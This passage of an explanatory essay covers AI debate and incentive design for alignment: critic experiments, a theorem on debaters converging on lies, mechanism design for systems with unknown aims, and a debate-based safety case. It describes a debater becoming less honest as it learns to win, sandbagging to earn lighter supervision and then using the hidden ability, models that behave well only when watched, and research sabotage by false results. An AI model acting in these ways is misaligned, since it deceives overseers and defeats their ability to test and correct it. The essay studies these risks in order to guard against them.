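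In another experiment, the researchers used the answer key to reward Bob for telling the truth. When he only had to say whether Alice was right, he learned to do so reasonably well. When he had to convince the judge of the right verdict, he improved slowly. Bob could therefore recognize the truth more often than he could convince the judge of it, and a better reward rule alone would not remove that limit. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) likewise finds that debate improves the judge's verdicts only if the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge can use what the critic says.

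### Does the critic need training too?

In 2026, the research group Arcadia Alignment studied the effect of rewards without training a model. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to a problem and many criticisms of each solution. It then simulated stronger incentives by taking larger and larger samples of solutions and picking the one in each sample that a weaker judge scored highest. On programming problems without a critic, stronger selection made the chosen solutions more likely to convince the judge but less likely to be correct. Adding a critic removed this effect. Also picking the most damaging criticisms made no significant difference.

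Kenton and colleagues came to nearly the opposite conclusion. In preliminary runs, critics that didn't learn alongside Alice worked no better than no critic, so they consider it essential to train both. The two findings may be compatible. In training, Alice can reuse a trick that fools the judge from one problem to the next, and a critic that never changes can't adapt to it. Arcadia Alignment's method treats each problem separately, so Alice can't reuse tricks this way. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limitation, and its main results cover only 28 problems.

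### Debaters who also care about the verdict

In the experiments so far, the models have been trying to win. Kenton and colleagues also told Alice to give wrong answers, but training overrode the instruction. Her accuracy started much lower than without it but reached about the same peak. They call this a mild test, since an instruction in a prompt is easier to unlearn than an aim acquired in training.

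Sornwanee's debaters mostly want to be picked but care slightly about whether the judge is right. They show what could happen if training hadn't removed that slight concern. The contrast between two debaters and three extends to any even and odd numbers, because only an even group can tie. In a tie, the answer that is easier to argue for wins. Whichever answer wins, the judge picks one of its supporters at random.

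| | Even number | Odd number |
|---|---|---|
| **Truth is easier to argue for, but debaters want the judge to be wrong** | All tell the truth | All lie |
| **Falsehood is easier to argue for, but debaters want the judge to be right** | All lie | All tell the truth |

The proof works backward from the last debater. In the top row with four debaters, suppose the last has heard two false answers and one true one. If it lies, the false side wins three to one and the debater has a 1/3 chance of being picked. If it tells the truth, the sides tie, truth wins the tie, and the debater's chance is 1/2. The gain of 1/6 outweighs its slight preference for the judge to be wrong, so it tells the truth. Earlier debaters can foresee that anyone who lies first will be alone on the losing side, so nobody lies.

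With five debaters, the last may hear two true answers and two false ones. Whichever side it joins will win three to two, and its chance of being picked is 1/3 either way. It therefore chooses the verdict it prefers, which means lying. The others foresee this, so anyone who tells the truth first will be alone. All five lie, although each cares far more about being picked than about misleading the judge.

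By the same argument, only the last debater's preference matters in an odd-numbered group. In a group of five, for example, if the last debater wanted the judge to be right, all five would tell the truth, even if the other four slightly preferred her to be wrong. A designer who uses an even number of debaters is therefore relying on the truth being easier to argue for, while one who uses an odd number is relying on the last debater's aims.

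The theorem assumes that there are only two possible answers, that every debater knows which is right and predicts perfectly what the others will do, and that the judge counts evidence without asking why a debater chose it. With n debaters, each must value getting the verdict they want less than 1/n² as much as being picked, or less than 1/25 as much when there are five. The debate must also be long enough to overcome the judge's first impression. If she starts out thinking that the falsehood is nine times as likely as the truth, and each piece of evidence for the truth is 10% stronger, Sornwanee's condition requires at least 22 rounds.

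The order of speaking matters just as much. If three or more debaters had to answer at the same time, all telling the truth and all lying would both be equilibria, since anyone who deviated alone would lose. A group with an even number of debaters will tell the truth on questions where it is easier to argue for and lie on questions where it is harder. The theorem is useful because it shows that competition can turn a very small preference, shared by all the debaters or held by one of them, into a unanimous lie. It is not a good basis for choosing the size of a panel.

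### Rewards for a system whose aims are unknown

In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, Bergemann, Koh and Morris treat an AI system much as economists treat an employee. The designer can't set the system's aims, and she doesn't know its aims, abilities or information. She can only add rewards to its existing aims or forbid some actions.

Unlike the agents in most of this theory, an AI system acts after it reports, so it has to be obedient as well as honest. Rewards that deter lying and disobedience separately may not deter the two combined. For example, a capable system might fail a test on purpose, get the light supervision meant for a weak system, and then use the ability it hid. A system can hide an ability but can't fake one, which helps the designer. Abilities therefore work like documents that an agent can withhold but not forge, and a version of the revelation principle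 holds.

One application is to sandbagging, where a system deliberately does badly on tests. As in Crawford and Sobel's model, the system's preferred action differs from the designer's by some bias. The designer tests the system and then decides which actions to permit. If more capable systems are less biased, she can do as well as if she had known each system's abilities and bias from the start, because she gives capable systems more freedom and they therefore have a reason to show their abilities. Testing is useless if more capable systems are more biased, since they hide their abilities to avoid being restricted. Her best option is then to give every system the same set of permitted actions.

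A more hopeful result concerns a weak monitor that chooses the rewards of a stronger system. The monitor may be biased, but it can observe the stronger system's bias. If the designer carefully chooses which reward schedules the monitor may use, the monitor will pick one that leads the stronger system to do exactly what the human wants, even if the human doesn't know either bias.

Results like this one depend on the system valuing the designer's rewards alongside its own aims. Bergemann and colleagues treat rewards for AI systems as free and unlimited in some of their models, so a large enough reward can outweigh any other aim. That may be reasonable during training, when the reward directly changes the system. It is less clear what it would mean to offer a reward to a system after training, and a system that doesn't value rewards won't respond to them. Forbidding an action works whether or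 not the system values rewards, as long as the designer can enforce the ban.

Such problems can arise even if a model doesn't understand its situation or plan to deceive anyone. If developers retrain a model whenever they catch it misbehaving, they leave the misbehavior they miss uncorrected. Repeated often enough, this can select for models that behave well only where someone is likely to notice misbehavior.

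Rewards for correct verdicts also do not constrain a debate's other effects. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) points out that a correct verdict does not determine what else the debaters convey to the judge.

### What a safety case has to assume about training

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute have set out what a developer would need to show before relying on debate. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, consider an AI system that does research inside an AI company and could sabotage it, for example by producing false results. The company trains the system through debate to be honest and continues to train it while it is in use. Their argument that the system is safe rests on four claims:

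1. The system has become good at the debate game.
2. Being good at the game means that it is mostly honest.
3. It will not become significantly less honest while in use.
4. The setting can tolerate some errors.

The first claim requires what they call exploration guarantees. Training has to try enough different behavior that it would have found a better strategy if one existed. Win rates can't show this, just as they couldn't in Irving and colleagues' debates. Kenton and colleagues used a more informative test, matching Alice and Bob against slightly earlier and later versions of each other. Later versions stopped doing consistently better about 40% of the way through training. This suggests that both had stopped improving, but it doesn't show that they had found the best strategies available. A model deliberately holding back could produce the same result.

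Kenton and colleagues' Bob became less honest as it got better at winning, which is a reason for caution about the second claim. A designer could answer that Alice would be the system in use, and Alice's solutions stayed accurate. But Kenton and colleagues measured accuracy only for Alice's final answers, in a subject with an answer key. For a research assistant, the reasoning and the reported results matter too.

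Continued training supports the third claim only if the debates keep catching dishonesty as the system's work changes. If the system meets a kind of question on which the judge is easy to fool, further training will reward it for fooling her. The fourth claim limits where a company could use such a system. A mostly honest system may be good enough for research in which many small results add up and people can correct mistakes later, but not for a decision in which one false report could do irreversible harm. Buhl and colleagues present the whole argument as a sketch and identify open problems that researchers would have to solve before it could become compelling.
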